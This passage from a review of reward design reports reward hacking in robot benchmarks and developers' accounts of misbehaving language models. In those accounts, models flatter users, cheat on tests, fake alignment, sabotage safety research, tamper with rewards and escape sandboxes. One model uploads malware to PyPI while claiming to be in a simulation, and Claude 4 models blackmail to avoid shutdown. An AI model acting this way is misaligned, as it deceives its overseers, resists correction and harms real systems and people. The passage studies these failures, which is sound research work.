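The two low correlations have different causes. In Assistax, the raters gave higher scores than the benchmark because they often could not see whether the tool was touching the patient, so some of the disagreement is probably their error. In HumanoidBench, they gave much lower scores because the benchmark rewarded upright, forward-moving behaviour that they did not regard as walking or crawling. Nearly all their ratings there were also low, and such a narrow range makes a high correlation less likely.

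Nine of the 67 walking and crawling policies earned more than 75 per cent of the return that HumanoidBench counts as success. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and the videos show robots flailing their limbs. To find out whether the training or the benchmark caused this, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both scored about as well as the trained policies. The benchmark's walking reward combines upright posture, speed and low effort, none of which requires the robot to take steps.

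In the Assistax benchmark, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's own reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kN of force. That is about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The same policy scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward that represents human preferences.

*PhySA* (2026), which proposes a rival method, describes a similar failure. A humanoid trained on Eureka's rewards moved its legs but ended each episode within 3 millimetres of where it started. The benchmark gives 5 points per step for staying upright. Earlier in training, the Eureka humanoid earned 4.73 points per step, more than the 4.37 earned by PhySA's humanoid, which was moving forward but using more effort to do so.

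Replacing the benchmark with a vision model does not fully solve the problem. When Claude Opus 5 rated completion in the BIRD videos, its ratings of poor and middling policies were about as close to the benchmark score as people's were. For the best policies, its average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 for people. A search that relies on such a model therefore has more trouble picking the best reward as the policies improve. The model also rated videos that did not show what mattered, and the researchers noticed this only when they watched the videos.

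*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that human comments made a large difference in a racing game. All ten searches with human comments produced agents that stayed within the limits on collisions and driving off the course, compared with three of ten when a language model supplied the feedback. The best agents sometimes finished ahead of GT Sophy, an established expert-level racing agent.

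### How much searches vary

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, ran both Eureka and their own method, LEARN-Opt, ten times on each of five tasks. Repeated runs help show how good a reward a single search is likely to produce. LEARN-Opt does not need a task metric, because a language model reads a description of the task and writes three programs that evaluate the policies and vote on the best reward.

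Each search used one fixed seed for all its training. Cardenoso and Caarls then retrained the final rewards on four new seeds and compared them with the simulator's original, human-written rewards. The table shows the average of the ten searches, followed by the best.

| Task and metric | Original reward | Eureka | LEARN-Opt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 7.04 | 5.55 / 7.82 | 5.30 / 8.07 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 3.99 / 5.90 | 4.46 / 5.42 |
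| Cabinet, share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.15 / 0.52 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 / 0.34 | 0.75 / 0.39 |
| Cartpole, squared error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 / 4.52 | 5.59 / 3.40 |

On every task, the average search by either method produced a worse reward than the original. The best of ten searches beat the original in eight of the ten comparisons, but some of the margins were small. Cardenoso and Caarls also picked the best search using the same four runs they report, so its score is probably too high. They needed a task metric to pick it, so a designer who used LEARN-Opt because no metric was available could not pick the best search this way.

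LEARN-Opt's rewards often worked better on the seed used in the search than on new ones. In the cabinet task, the robot held the drawer open for 36 per cent of steps on the original seed and 15 per cent on the others. This matters if the designer plans to train new agents on the reward later, but not if the designer needs only one good policy and keeps the one from the search.

These experiments used GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, and the Eureka runs used fewer rewards per round than the original Eureka experiments. Cardenoso and Caarls also tried LEARN-Opt with several other models from 2025, and with almost all of them the average search still did worse than the original rewards. Later models may be more consistent.

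### Automated and human-written rewards

Ma and colleagues claim that automated rewards outperform human ones. This is well supported for the best reward from a large search, scored on the metric that guided the search. The LEARN-Opt study shows that the claim does not extend to the typical result of a single search with a small model. The comparison with human rewards is also uneven, because Eureka tried up to 400 rewards per task against one written by a human. Dierkes and colleagues greatly improved a human-written reward for Humanoid just by tuning its weights with an ordinary search program. Some of Eureka's advantage may therefore come from searching with the metric rather than from the language model.

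Human-written rewards may also lose because their designers tuned them with a different algorithm. Lee and colleagues trained every reward with SAC, and Cardenoso and Caarls used A2C. Booth and colleagues found reward overfitting in Hungry Thirsty, which suggests that changing the algorithm could be enough to make a good reward look bad.

The ratings of the unnatural walking policies cast doubt on benchmark scores as a measure of intent, whoever or whatever wrote the reward. They do not show that people would have written better rewards, because all the rated videos came from automated searches and none showed policies trained on human-written rewards. People had also written the faulty HumanoidBench reward, which most of the methods used to choose between candidates. When Lee and colleagues compared human-written rewards with automatically generated ones, the human-written rewards scored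 worst for following instructions, although a language model gave those scores.

The ratings come from only two people, both authors of the study, who knew its purpose and were unusually familiar with the tasks. They agreed well on completion in the 24 videos that both rated (correlation 0.83) but less well on naturalness (0.54). Other raters might disagree about small flaws, such as a slightly clumsy arm movement, but probably not about obvious ones, such as a robot hopping backwards. One language model wrote all of BIRD's rewards, and its training data may have included these public benchmarks.

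BIRD, RDA and LEARN-Opt were all tested on simulated robots, where a failed policy wastes only computing time. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of language models that program robots, notes that trials on hardware use robot time and may need someone to supervise them or reset the equipment. DrEureka, an extension of Eureka, therefore searches for rewards in simulation and compares only the resulting policies on a real robot. A designer who did this for the scratching task would need to measure contact force in the simulator first, because a policy that presses with 3 kN could not be tested safely on a patient.

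## Developers' reports from training deployed models

Companies that train language models sometimes publish reports tracing an unwanted behaviour in their own models to a particular reward or training choice. These reports can show that an effect known from small experiments also occurs in full-scale training. Developers report only behaviour that they noticed and chose to publish, however, so the reports cannot show how often the effect occurs. They also rarely show what changing one setting would have done, because a developer usually has only one large run. Deng and colleagues, by contrast, could repeat their small coding runs with changed settings, using about 9,000 GPU-hours.

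### User ratings and flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It first attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and within days published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

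During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weights on these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model handled memory and more recent data.

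Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. For example, if a candid answer earned 0.3 more reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes narrowed that gap by 0.12, a developer who tested the changes separately would find the candid answer still ahead by 0.18 each time. With all three in place, the flattering answer would be ahead by 0.06.

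OpenAI does not report a training run without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from that signal and how much from the other changes.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the model's sycophancy for different reasons. Automated tests of skills and personality generally gave good results, but none of the tests used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's rules for its models discourage it. The safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, but the trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward, so a model that had learned to please raters would do well on both the trial and the reward.

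The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said that the model felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the user trial had gone well, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

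### A reward that favoured goblins

In a later case, OpenAI identified the responsible reward more directly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The habit grew again with GPT-5.4.

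The first clue was that ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins. The average response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions with that personality as without it. This alone did not show that the reward was the cause, because the personality's prompt asked for playful language and could have produced the mentions by itself.

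OpenAI then compared answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the data sets.

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion, though from a much lower level. Li, Pandey and Chen saw a similar spillover between prompts in their small multiplication network. OpenAI also points to a second route, through later supervised training. Developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for that training, so a habit that spreads during reinforcement learning can enter the examples and become stronger.

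OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool, Codex.

There is good evidence that the reward caused the habit, although OpenAI does not report training the same model without that reward. The drop in mentions of goblins in March does not test this, because it came from removing the personality option, not retraining. Prime Intellect's experiments with secretly rewarded words provide the missing control on a small scale. OpenAI was also fortunate that this side effect was a word, which a program can count much more easily than flattery.

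### Loopholes faster than repairs

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that training environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour when they reward cheating or when a model can solve them only by cheating. An environment here is a task together with the files, tools and grading program that the model works with.

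In February 2026, Anthropic noticed two unwanted habits while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even when the task didn't mention a reviewer. It had apparently learned this in environments whose prompts did mention one. It also kept exploiting a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these habits.

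By spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each case, and loopholes and configuration errors began to appear faster than the company could fix them. It also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, a practice it tries to avoid because it could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning.

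In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. During that time, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments and reinstated them only after repairs. That figure includes environments with broken tasks or configuration errors as well as those that models had exploited. It undercounts flawed environments because some escaped detection and reviewers mistook some correct warnings for false alarms. Those mistakes kept the affected environments in training for longer.

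### Training on hackable environments on purpose

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether such loopholes matter by deliberately training a model on them. They gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making the test program exit early with a code that signals success. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding environments that they knew were vulnerable.

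At about the same point that the model learned to hack its rewards, it began to misbehave in ways that the environments had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When they had it work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training with chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved on tasks where it used tools.

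The researchers also kept the faulty reward but added one line to the prompt during reinforcement learning that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model still hacked more than 99 per cent of the time, but its other misaligned behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Their explanation is that a model learns to associate itself with misbehaviour in general when it cheats against instructions, but not when it has permission. Anthropic also used this method, called inoculation prompting, in a separate study from October 2025, which trained a model on demonstrations of test hacking with prompts that requested the hacks. That model did not learn to hack.

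The reward stayed the same in this comparison, so the result is unusually direct evidence about a single training choice. It is weaker evidence of how often the problem arises in ordinary training, because the researchers taught the model about the hacks and picked environments where those hacks would work.

In 2026, Anthropic tried the idea again with a newer model and a wider range of faults, training a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 environments that models had hacked in earlier runs or reviewers had found hackable. Anthropic reports that the model broke out of simulated sandboxes, attacked simulated company systems, tampered with its own reward function and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. In tests without a clear grader, it appeared aligned.

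One test was a simplified copy of a real incident in which OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The task had no honest solution, and the researchers made the break-in easy to test the model's willingness rather than its skill. The model trained on loopholes attacked in 38 per cent of runs (uncertainty range roughly 26 to 52 per cent). Anthropic found no attacks by the eight production models it tested.

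Anthropic also tested the model from before the extra training, and it did not misbehave to the same degree. That comparison alone cannot separate the effect of the loopholes from that of more reinforcement learning. The production models had also been through a great deal of reinforcement learning and did not attack, which is some evidence that the loopholes mattered. A run on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would be a cleaner test. The training mix consisted entirely of known loopholes, which is much worse than Anthropic's normal mix, so the 38 per cent figure is not an estimate of the risk from an ordinary run.

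### The environments left out of Mythos 5

An incident involving Claude Mythos 5 gave Anthropic a reason to compare two ways of training the same model. During a cybersecurity exercise in 2026, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. The prompt wrongly stated that the model had no internet access. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it was not. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing the task.

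The company searched its training data and found no single cause. Mild forms of biased reasoning fell from 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning to 2.0 per cent late in it. This suggests that the rewards were not consistently encouraging the behaviour, which should otherwise have become more common.

Anthropic found a training choice that probably made things worse. It had prepared a few "alignment environments", which reward a model for respecting limits. In one type, the developer makes an ordinary task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle. The model earns reward only if it accepts failure and does not try to get around the obstacle.

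Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early versions of its alignment environments and one without them. The second version also had a new penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions, so the environments were not the only difference between the two. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Employees found it much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the alignment environments made models lazy. Anthropic released the second version.

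After the incident, the company compared Mythos 5 with another model that shared its training up to a checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning, then trained on a wider set of alignment environments. A language model scored both models for biased reasoning in simulated scenarios, from 1 (best) to 10.

| Model | Median score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint | 6 | 5.2 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4 | 4.1 |
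| With more alignment environments | 2 | 2.8 |

Anthropic now considers leaving the environments out a mistake and no longer believes that they were a major cause of laziness. The comparison is much more informative than one between different models. For example, in another simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs and the newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31 per cent, but many parts of their training differed. However, the table covers only one trained model per condition. Anthropic also added a broader set of environments than the few it had originally left out, and restoring only those few might have helped less.

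### Blackmail without a faulty reward

Gaps in training can cause unwanted behaviour, even when the reward is not faulty. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations: safety training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour, training for other skills had encouraged it, or safety training had failed to cover such situations. They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training had used chats without tools, whereas in the tests the model acted on its own with tools. They think the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

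Part of their evidence is that misalignment fell during later reinforcement learning, even in a comparison run without any of the new remedies. If the rewards had been teaching blackmail, misalignment should have risen. The rest of the evidence comes from adding different examples to Claude Sonnet 4's training and measuring how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

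| Added training examples | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice examples are the most informative because they looked quite unlike the tests, so they could not simply teach the model to recognise the tests. But the success of good examples does not prove that their absence caused the problem, since they might also have suppressed a habit that came from a faulty reward. The falling rate during reinforcement learning is more direct evidence against a faulty reward as the cause.

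Most of these experiments used supervised training, but Kutasov and colleagues also altered the reinforcement learning environments used for safety. They added descriptions of tools the model did not need and varied the system prompts, without changing the users' requests. Misaligned behaviour fell substantially. The environments needed to look more like the situations in which the model would later act, but a developer who assumed the reward was at fault might have spent the time rewriting it instead.
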